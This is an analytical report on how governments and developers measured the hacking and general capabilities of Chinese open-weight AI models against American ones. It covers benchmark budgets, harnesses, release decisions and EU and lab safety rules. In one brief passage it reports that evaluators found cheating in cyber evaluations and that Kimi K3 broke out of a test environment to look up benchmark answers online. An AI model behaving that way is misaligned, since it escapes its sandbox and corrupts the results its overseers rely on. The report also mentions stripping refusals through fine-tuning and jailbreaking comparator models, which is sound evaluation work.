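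### A cheaper model, compared with what?

CAISI's cost comparison depended even more on the comparator. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

GPT-5.4 mini is a reasonable match by CAISI's measure, with a combined score of 749 to V4 Pro's 800. But the price filter removes the expensive models that a buyer would save the most by replacing with V4 Pro. CAISI found V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 in maths and science, so someone who needs a model for either would want to know the difference in cost between those two. The performance filter may favour V4 Pro. If public benchmarks overstate V4 Pro's capabilities, as CAISI's results suggest, the filter could have excluded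 cheaper American models that are just as capable overall.

CAISI also counted costs only for tasks that both models solved. Customers pay for failed attempts too, so the model that is cheaper on those tasks may not be cheaper per solved task overall. The type of task also affects which model is cheaper. V4 Pro costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input but about a fifth as much for input it has already processed, which would tend to favour V4 Pro on long agent tasks that reread the same material.

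### Who gains from a wide or narrow gap

DeepSeek wants customers, and a small capability gap helps it sell a cheap model. But DeepSeek admits in its report that it lags by several months, which makes the report more credible than a simple claim of parity would be.

CAISI also has interests, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order on Fable 5 and has a stake in American technological leadership. CAISI's previous study of DeepSeek, which its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), headlined *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found the company's models behind in performance, cost, security and adoption. In 2026, however, CAISI reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American comparator and called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested. Those findings count against the idea that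 CAISI publishes only what makes DeepSeek look bad. Its political interest is also unclear, because a wide gap suggests that American policy is working and a narrow one can justify tighter controls.

Other estimates fall between two and eight months. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used Artificial Analysis' index and found V4 Pro level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was 2.2 months older. Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. Neither figure depends on DeepSeek's or CAISI's choice of tests, but each index has its own mix of tests, and neither lag is specific to dangerous capabilities.

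### "Months behind" in Washington

American policymakers were using such figures before V4 Pro came out. An earlier report by the House committee on China put the American lead at about three months rather than the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. In written testimony to the same committee in April 2026, Mahmood said that China was generally considered to be about seven months behind and argued that lawmakers should view Chinese companies' successes in the context of a state-backed campaign to steal American technology. After V4 Pro's release, one expert in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* wrote that closing loopholes in export controls could open a lead of "years, not months". People can thus cite a lead of either three or seven months in support of similar demands for action.

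On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* announcement (2026) says the inquiry also examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones. In the report, the two committees reject the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in areas critical to national security, particularly cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

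The chairs cite a September test in which an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which they note had been considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. This resembles the ExploitBench result that Anthropic reported that month, in which an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview. The chairs also cite NIST's finding that Zhipu's model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released, but that comparison is no evidence of how close the model is to closed ones.

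By the chairs' own account, the lag on this task was five months, only one month less than the figure they reject. The weak part of the assumption was the word "safely," because a model five months behind could now do more damage than before. The chairs' evidence also doesn't contradict CAISI's estimate of eight months, which averages five domains and describes a different model released in April.

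The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. That is a better basis for policy on dangerous capabilities, because if a downloadable model can build working exploits, defenders have to deal with it whether the best closed model is two months ahead or eight. The lag still helps estimate when the next dangerous capability might spread.

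Much of the chairs' programme doesn't depend on the lag. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists proposals to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, to record which models a product contains, and to build American open-weight alternatives. Those proposals rest mainly on worries about dependence and hidden behaviour, which would remain even if Chinese models were a year behind. The chairs also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically, and the results would depend on the same choices of tests and comparators on which DeepSeek and CAISI differed.

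## Government cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Governments had already begun the systematic testing that the two committee chairs asked for. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart AISI published three assessments of how well Chinese open-weight models can hack. All three found that the Chinese models were behind the best American ones, but the size of the gap depended on which American models the testers used and the budget they set for each model.

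### Three assessments in one month

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, covers a model that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had released three weeks earlier. CAISI used the same statistical method as for DeepSeek V4 Pro but added a separate score for hacking. Across all subjects, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On hacking alone, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

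The hacking score draws partly on ExploitBench, which tests models on building exploits for Chrome and also gives them the patch that fixes the flaw. GLM-5.2 completed 21.4% of the steps towards running its own code, and Mythos Preview completed 57.2%. GLM-5.2 was "four months behind" Opus 4.6, but it completed just over a third as many steps as Mythos Preview, which is two months older than GLM-5.2.

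AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. AISI also tested the models on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. The lag of 4 to 7 months comes from these matches, compared with 6 to 10 months in AISI's tests of models from 2025.

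DeepSeek V4 Pro fell outside that range on the simulated network. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading model for hacking even then, so V4 Pro lagged the leading models by more than seven months on this task. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has far fewer networks to test on. The match between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 is better supported because the two institutes found it using largely different tasks.

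The third assessment, UK AISI and CAISI's joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and four days before the weights were due. The table shows its results beside CAISI's earlier ones. The decimals for the joint test come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

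| Model | ExploitBench, CAISI | ExploitBench, joint test | The Last Ones, average step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 24.4% | 11 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | not tested | 32.2% | 17 of 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | no separate score | no separate score |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | no separate score | no separate score |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | no separate score | no separate score |
| "Most cyber-capable" US models, average | not used | 76.2% | 28.5 of 32 |

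Kimi K3 failed to run its own code through any of the 41 Chrome flaws, whereas the leading American models did so through 20 on average. On the simulated network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. K3's other nine runs must have averaged about 15 steps, so its overall average of 17 matches neither the successful run nor a typical failure.

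UK AISI and CAISI do not name the American models in their average, so readers cannot use release dates to work out how many months K3 trails. The unnamed group also made GLM-5.2 appear further behind than it had in an earlier comparison. On 8 July, the best score in CAISI's table was 36 points above GLM-5.2's. Two weeks later, the American average was 52 points above GLM-5.2's score, even though that score had risen. The group probably includes Mythos 5, for which Anthropic had reported 78%. A reader who saw only the two gaps might conclude that China had fallen further behind.

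K3's combined hacking score is also less certain than the others. The way K3 was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run, so the score is based on ExploitBench alone.

### One model, two scores

Neither institute explains why GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in one report and 24.4% in the next. The difference is about 20 of the 656 steps (16 for each of 41 flaws). CAISI gives its score a standard error of 0.9 points, and if the second score had the same error, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in fifty. However, results on steps for the same flaw tend to be correlated, so the real error could be larger.

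The settings may have changed between CAISI's first test and the joint test. For the first, CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software, and allowed each model 300 messages per task. It also turned on a feature called AutoNudge, which, judging by its name, probably prompts a model to continue if it stops early. UK AISI and CAISI don't give the message limit, the harness or the number of runs for the joint test. A change in any of these could account for a three-point difference.

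K3 beat GLM-5.2 by 7.8 points in the same test, so the discrepancy doesn't change their ranking. But combining K3's score from the joint assessment with GLM-5.2's from the earlier report would give K3 a lead of 10.8 points, almost 40% wider.

Scores differ more when the tester changes. In its June system card, Anthropic reported ExploitBench scores of 69% for Mythos Preview, 40% for Opus 4.8 and 34% for GPT-5.5. CAISI measured 57.2%, 38.1% and 40.7% for the same models. Both Anthropic models scored lower in CAISI's tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher and overtook Opus 4.8. Anthropic's skill at running its own models could explain this pattern without any cheating. So could differences between the harness supplied with ExploitBench, which Anthropic used, and CAISI's rebuilt version. The published details are not sufficient to determine which explanation is correct.

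### Whom the settings favoured

Most of the settings in these tests were reasonable, but few were neutral.

| Setting | What the testers did | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Filters outside the model | Switched them off for the US models in CAISI's test and the joint test | Raises US scores above what the public versions would get |
| Trained refusals | CAISI left them on for every model | Lowers the score of any model that refuses |
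| Harness | CAISI used one simple harness for most agent tasks | Penalises models that gain most from a better one |
| Tuning for each model | AISI did none for the open-weight models | Probably understates them slightly, by AISI's account |
| Prompt for maths | CAISI used Z.ai's own | Raises GLM-5.2's maths scores |
| Hosting | CAISI ran GLM-5.2 itself, in a compressed form | Could lower GLM-5.2's scores, though CAISI's checks found no significant loss |
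| Budget | AISI capped tokens equally | Ignores that the open-weight models are cheaper |

Switching off the American models' filters was right for measuring what the models can do, but not for measuring how much of that capability the public can use. CAISI tested public access separately by running ten ExploitBench tasks on the versions people use, with the filters on. GLM-5.2 attempted all ten without refusing.

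Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its trained refusals, but leaving them in place can hardly have affected GLM-5.2's exploit score. Although the model refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests, it treated building an exploit as ordinary technical work. K3's safeguards didn't interfere either. The American models also kept their trained refusals, and CAISI does not report how often they refused once the outer filters were off. Any such refusals would have made the measured gap too narrow.

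The maths prompt is a small example of how much tuning can matter. CAISI found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Its scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match, after rounding, those it published in May, so it apparently used the prompt only for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one contest-maths test, between V4 Pro's 97.1% and GPT-5.5's 100%, but would probably have come last without the prompt. CAISI reports no comparable prompt for the hacking tasks, where tuning would have been more informative for policymakers.

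Cheating could also bias the comparisons in favor of whichever model cheats more often. AISI reported on 21 July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and K3 later broke out of a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Neither institute describes a check for cheating in the three assessments.

### What ten attempts are worth

One success in ten sounds like a poor result for K3, but an attacker may be able to try ten times. If each run has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

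1 − (1 − 0.1)^10 = 1 − 0.349 = 65%.

That is about what the two most reliable American models achieve in a single run. By this measure, K3's disadvantage is partly cost.

The calculation assumes that K3's true success rate is 10%, but a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45% could plausibly have produced one success in ten. At those extremes, the chance of at least one success in ten runs would be about 3% or nearly 100%. The calculation also assumes that every run starts afresh with the same chance of success. That is reasonable when the same model attacks the same simulated network, but it may not hold for real targets. If K3 could always break into one company in ten and never into the other nine, repeated attempts on the same company would not raise its chance of success.

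The attacker must also be able to tell when an attempt has succeeded, and the network must not change between attempts. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but a real company might notice the first failed attempt and fix the weakness before the second.

Repeated runs also cost money. Using developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run would cost roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ. At the advertised prices, $85 would buy one run of Opus, almost two of GLM-5.2 or 71 of V4 Pro. If V4 Pro had just a 1% chance of completing the network on each run, 71 runs would give it a 51% chance of at least one success. If its chance were zero, the extra runs wouldn't help, and a test of ten runs can't distinguish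 between these two cases.

A useful way to combine price and reliability is the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A model that costs $85 a run and succeeds seven times in ten costs about $121 per success. One that costs $46 and succeeds once in ten costs $460, so the cheaper model is the more expensive way to get the job done. But at $1.19 a run, a success rate of 1% is enough to bring the cost per success down to $119. (These pairings of price and success rate are hypothetical, because AISI gives no price for K3 or for the American models that completed the network.)

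AISI reports costs for short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. Like CAISI's cost comparison for V4 Pro, these figures leave out money spent on failures, and this omission favours the less reliable model.

### Equal tokens, equal money or equal attempts

Testers can give two models the same number of tokens, the same amount of money or the same number of tries, and this choice can determine which model looks stronger. Giving them equal tokens is suitable for comparing skill, but it doesn't show how much longer a cheaper model could run for the same price. Giving them equal money is suitable for judging what criminals on a budget could do, and it heavily favours V4 Pro. The models' prices would matter less to a well-funded state. Giving them equal tries makes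 most sense when a failed attack alerts the defender, because the attacker may then get only one or two chances, however cheap each one is.

Even a cap that is the same for every model can favour one of them. ExploitBench's limit of 300 messages favours a model that gets more done in each message. For its capture-the-flag tasks, CAISI set a limit of one million "weighted" tokens. It counted output in full, new input at 23%, and all input, including text the model rereads, at 2%. A run that wrote 300,000 tokens and took in 500,000 new ones could therefore read about 29 million tokens in total before reaching the limit. This cap is much more generous than it looks beside AISI's limits of 2.5 million or 50 million tokens, which count every token equally.

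The result also depends on how testers divide the tokens between runs. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A tester who split 100 million tokens into ten runs of 10 million would probably record ten failures for a model that might have succeeded in one long run. McFadyen and colleagues found the same tendency outside hacking, where spreading a fixed budget over several separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks in which the model has to build on its earlier work.

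### How scores rise with the budget

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on hacking tasks. In the post's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a little over five points per doubling. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

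A tester with a small token budget would also see slower progress among the leading models. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

The estimated lag of 4 to 7 months could therefore be too short, because it comes from short tasks with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. AISI repeated the comparison at 50 million tokens on its full set of 96 tasks, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models, so the estimate is fairly robust to the token budget. The difference in ability between GLM-5.2 and the newest closed models may still grow with the budget, but the lag in months would not show this.

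A single run is affordable even with a high token budget. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run of up to 50 million tokens, and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive when many tasks are each run several times. Evaluators can save money by using the token budget with the lowest cost per success. With a smaller budget, runs end before the model can finish, and with a larger one, the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. But the best budget depends on the model, so a single limit can be close to ideal for one side of a comparison and too high or too low for the other.

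METR, a group that measures what AI agents can do, sensibly argues that a model's score is enough on its own if it barely changes with spending, but that the measure has to account for spending if the score rises steeply with it (METR, 2026). The evidence from AISI and Irregular clearly shows that hacking scores rise steeply with spending.

### Can a harness change the order?

CAISI tested every model with the same harness, ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. This keeps differences between harnesses from biasing the comparison, but it may put some models at a disadvantage, because some gain much more than others from a more elaborate harness.

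*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five closed models in three harnesses on GAIA, a test of general office tasks such as searching the web and reading files. The first harness was ReAct, the second split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checked the results, and the third wrote a full plan before acting. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a difference of 28 points. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points.

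A different model led in each of the three harnesses. Starace's figures imply that GPT-5.5 came first in ReAct with about 76%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 69% and Opus 4.7 with 56%. Opus 4.7 led with 84% in the harness with the planner, actor and rater, and Gemini led with 86% in the harness that planned first. An official who saw only one of these tests could have concluded that any of the three companies was ahead, depending on the harness.

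Opus's lead is the least secure of these results. A software fault spoiled many of its runs, and its 84% score excludes them. If they count as failures, Opus scores about 70% and loses its lead. The ReAct runs also used different web tools and had no text editor, so some of the 28 points may come from the tools. On the harder tasks, Opus gained at least as much as Anthropic's smaller models, although Starace expected stronger models to depend less on the harness.

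Starace cites a more reassuring study by Ndzomga (2026), which covered 33 harnesses and eight benchmarks. Absolute scores shifted with the harness, but the order of the models stayed stable. The two findings are compatible. A ranking of 70 configurations can be stable overall while the top three, which have similar scores, trade places, and policy disputes are usually about the top few.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how an average can conceal this. The study tested six models on four benchmarks of safe behaviour, such as avoiding bias or flattery, and scored 60,112 responses. Averaged over all models, ReAct and a multi-agent harness changed the safety scores by less than two points. A third harness, which split each question into parts and often dropped the multiple-choice options, lowered them by 7.3 points. The type of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in results,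 compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

But on the flattery test, that third harness lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. This shifts the difference between their scores by 35.6 points, nearly as much as the spread between the best and worst of the six models when they answered directly. The average effect over six models can be close to zero even when the effect on one pair is large, so someone comparing two models needs to know the effect on that pair.

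These studies did not test hacking, and Starace's included no open-weight models, so they can't show whether a better harness would have helped GLM-5.2 more than GPT-5.5. But they make it risky to assume that a common harness affects both equally. Rerunning the main comparison in one other harness would be an easy check, and neither institute reports having done so for GLM-5.2 or K3.

### Kimi K3 after its release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro

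AISI said in July that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public. Moonshot has since released them, TechInformed reports, but AISI's list of publications up to 26 October includes no such test. The two institutes updated their joint page on 12 August without saying what they had changed. As of late October, K3 therefore still had no official lag in months to compare with GLM-5.2's.

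Irregular tested a copy of K3 that it ran itself. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to complete a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had completed none of them. No publicly tested model had completed any by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026, only months before K3. K3 had no confirmed success on a harder set of open-ended searches for flaws in real software. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with knowledge of hacking than with staying reliable over long tasks. The report doesn't give K3's number of attempts or its budget, so the result can't show how often K3 would succeed.

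The Decoder offers another explanation for K3's weakness at hacking. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Fable's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on its answers could have picked up Fable's general skills but not its ability to build exploits. If this speculation is right, Moonshot could fix the weakness with its own training data.

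Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored much higher than K3, which was only three months older, on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks, and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training before releasing it in October. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%.

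Whether Moonshot "cut" the model's hacking skills depends on the comparator. K3.1 Pro scored 9.5 points lower than a version that nobody outside the company can use, failing 19% of the tasks instead of 9.5%, but almost 48 points higher than the Kimi model that people could already download. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and the relevant comparator for that aim is the best rival open-weight model. Moonshot says DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, which would put K3.1 Pro 4.7 points below the existing limit.

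Moonshot built the test, ran both models on it, and had an interest in that last figure, because a rival's higher score makes its own release look less consequential. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that the announcement was a launch post, not a technical report, and that nobody outside the company could check the numbers until the weights came out. AISI's list shows no test of K3.1 Pro either, but its newest entries are from before 4 November, when the weights were due.

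An outside test would also need to measure how easily users can restore what Moonshot removed. In October, AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that fine-tuning, or further training on new data, might undo the effect. The same may not hold for hacking. But if a modest amount of extra training brought K3.1 Pro back to 90.5%, it would score above DeepSeek's 85.7%, and the released version's 81% would understate the capability Moonshot had made available.

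## Release decisions and rules that judge one model against another

When Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro's hacking score with a rival's, it addressed a question every open-weight developer faces about a release's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what people can already download. A release's absolute risk is all the harm people could do with it, whatever else they have. OpenAI weighed both before it published the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Some rules for developers now also depend on comparisons between models, and a favourable result can reduce a company's duties.

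### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Attackers can retrain a model after downloading it, so a test of the released version would miss some of the danger. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They trained it to stop refusing, and then to do better at biology with a web browser and at hacking with a command line. They assumed an attacker with real expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. The team worked at OpenAI, so the company both developed the model and sponsored the comparison.

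In biology, the team compared the retrained model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In hacking, o3 was the only comparator.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge (unwritten laboratory know-how) | 1 point ahead | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory protocols) | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
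| Gryphon Free Response (long answers on biological threats) | Behind | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench (experiments that went wrong) | Behind | Clearly ahead |
| Four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Behind | No comparison |
| Five simulated networks | Both at 0% without hints | No comparison |

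Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The hacking tests are less informative about marginal risk because, without an open-weight comparator, they can't show whether gpt-oss gave hackers more capability than the models they could already download. The case for release rested instead on the model's low absolute capability. The team estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set, which would deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live network.

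### Which way the unequal treatment pushes

The open-weight models compared with gpt-oss got neither its extra training nor the same tools. To estimate how DeepSeek R1 would perform with browsing, the team tested Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on R1. The team had trained gpt-oss not to refuse questions, but used jailbreaks and repeated sampling when the other models refused questions on the Gryphon test.

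All these differences favour gpt-oss. With equal treatment its lead would probably shrink, and extra training for R1 might erase the 3-to-5-point gap on SecureBio's tests. The study therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss added in biology, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little. Wallace and colleagues similarly argue that a rival that beats gpt-oss despite these disadvantages really is more capable.

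The TroubleshootingBench result is harder to dismiss, because even the original gpt-oss, without the extra training, significantly outscored the open-weight rivals. Browsing might explain some of the lead, but the experts who wrote the test used protocols that nobody could find online. The test is also arguably the most relevant of the four in-house biology tests, because it covers practical steps that written instructions tend to leave out. A reader who gave it more weight than the others could reasonably conclude that gpt-oss did advance the biology capabilities of downloadable models.

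The comparison with o3 has its own bias, which favours release. For biology, the team used a "helpful-only" version of o3 that the public could not get. This is the right version for judging absolute capability, and OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" danger threshold. But the helpful-only version is a poor measure of what attackers already had. Wallace and colleagues call it an upper bound on what someone could extract from o3 through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. Comparing a new model with that upper bound therefore gives only a lower bound on what its release adds.

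OpenAI tested gpt-oss more thoroughly than its open-weight rivals. This was cautious about absolute risk, but it made the comparison between the models uneven. The unevenness ran against OpenAI's interest in finding little marginal risk, which weaker testing of gpt-oss would have served. The same scores would mislead a reader who used them to rank open-weight models by how dangerous they are.

The published scores for retrained gpt-oss could also mislead the next developer. Suppose a new open-weight model scores 50% as released and 60% after hostile retraining, and retrained gpt-oss scores 55%. A developer that compares its own 50% with the published 55% will report that its release adds nothing, even though its model scores five percentage points higher when both are retrained.

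Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to retrain every comparator. They did retrain OpenAI's own o4-mini to stop refusing, with the same mix of data as gpt-oss, so they could test whether gpt-oss had been weakened by filtering biology out of its training data. Apparently it had not. The rivals' weights were public, so the team could have retrained one of them the same way as a check.

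### Reference models in the EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives a developer fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The rule is in the code's safety chapter, which covers only models that pose "systemic risk", including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.

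A reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have completed the code's full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, and the developer of the new model must know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The code presumes this knowledge for a company's own models, and for other models only if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters. A developer can therefore rarely cite a competitor's closed model, so companies will mostly compare new models with their own older ones.

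The new model must then meet three conditions for each risk. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. The model's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" must be "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. The developer also must not know of any other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

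The developer of a model that qualifies can skip independent outside evaluation for that risk and doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must still justify the comparison to the AI Office, but if the comparison is wrong, the outsiders most likely to notice may not get to examine the model.

The code does not define "negligible", though much depends on the word. If two equally capable models are tested on five independent benchmarks, the new one has about a 3% chance of not outscoring the other on any of them (one half to the fifth power), so hardly any equally capable model would qualify without some margin. But on a benchmark of 200 tasks, with both models solving about half, chance can produce a difference of around 10 points, and a margin that wide would let through models that are noticeably more dangerous. The code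 calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement error, and this margin should count against the new model when data are limited.

Light-weight benchmarks also tend to be ones that strong models have already saturated, as they had CyberGym. A developer relying on such a test could in good faith judge two unequal models to be equal. The code's evaluation rules do guard against weak testing of the new model by requiring at least as much elicitation as the likely attackers could manage.

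Another provision has fewer safeguards. The code exempts a model from all its security commitments, which mainly protect the parameters from theft, if the model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But the provision doesn't specify which capabilities count or how to test them, and the safety margin applies only to reference models. A model's strengths can vary by subject, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's did, so a closed model could be worse than a free one on average but better at the capability a thief wants. Companies are supposed to interpret the code's terms in light of its purpose, so a careful developer would compare the models risk by risk.

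### When a competitor releases first

Companies' own safety policies can also involve a comparison with a rival's system if the rival has already released a dangerous one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability but without comparable protection. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

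To use the clause, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done, publicly announce its own change and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI would therefore have to compare both capabilities and safeguards. Underestimating the rival's safeguards or overestimating its capability would make the clause easier to use. The requirement to stay more protective would stop two companies with the same clause from repeatedly lowering their safeguards below each other's, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. This requirement offers much less protection when the rival's model is open-weight, because such a model has so few lasting safeguards that almost any at OpenAI would be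 more protective. Whether OpenAI could use the clause would then depend almost entirely on the judgment about overall risk.

Competitors also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less obvious way. Whenever its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". The framework does not attach the special conditions to this ordinary judgment, though OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

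Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to bring its own models' risks down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic reasons that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". It argues that if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, those developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

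The policy requires Anthropic to compare its models' capabilities and safeguards with those of relevant competitors if it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. Anthropic must also explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the risk report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. But the policy sets no method for the comparison, and outside review is mandatory only if the trust requests it or if a heavily redacted report covers models that can automate AI research.

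For models at that level, whether Anthropic has to wait can depend on the size of its measured lead. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, though it says it may also pause in other circumstances. A comparison that makes rivals look closer than they are would therefore release Anthropic from its strictest commitment, even though a wide lead helps its marketing.

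### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Ten days before the export order on Fable 5, President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gives agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order itself sets no comparative threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

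Developers of covered models can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this section as the basis for a mandatory licence. It names no reference model and makes no exception for abilities already available elsewhere, so a model that crosses the line would be covered even if others had crossed it earlier. Officials could still define the line by reference to a particular model, as the official who told Axios about the "bar" set by Mythos seemed to do, but outsiders could not check this because the line is classified.

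When the export controls ended, Anthropic promised early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. That promise depends on a comparison, so a later model that only matched Mythos 5 would fall outside it, although it could do just as much damage.

### The case for marginal risk

A restriction protects people only if it keeps attackers from something they can't get elsewhere, and it usually deprives legitimate users of something too. Suppose 1,000 attackers each make one attempt with a free model and 20% succeed, while a new model would raise that rate to 22%. With the new model, 220 attacks would succeed, but banning it would prevent only 20 of them because attackers could still use the free one. An official who expected the ban to prevent all 220 would overstate its benefit elevenfold.

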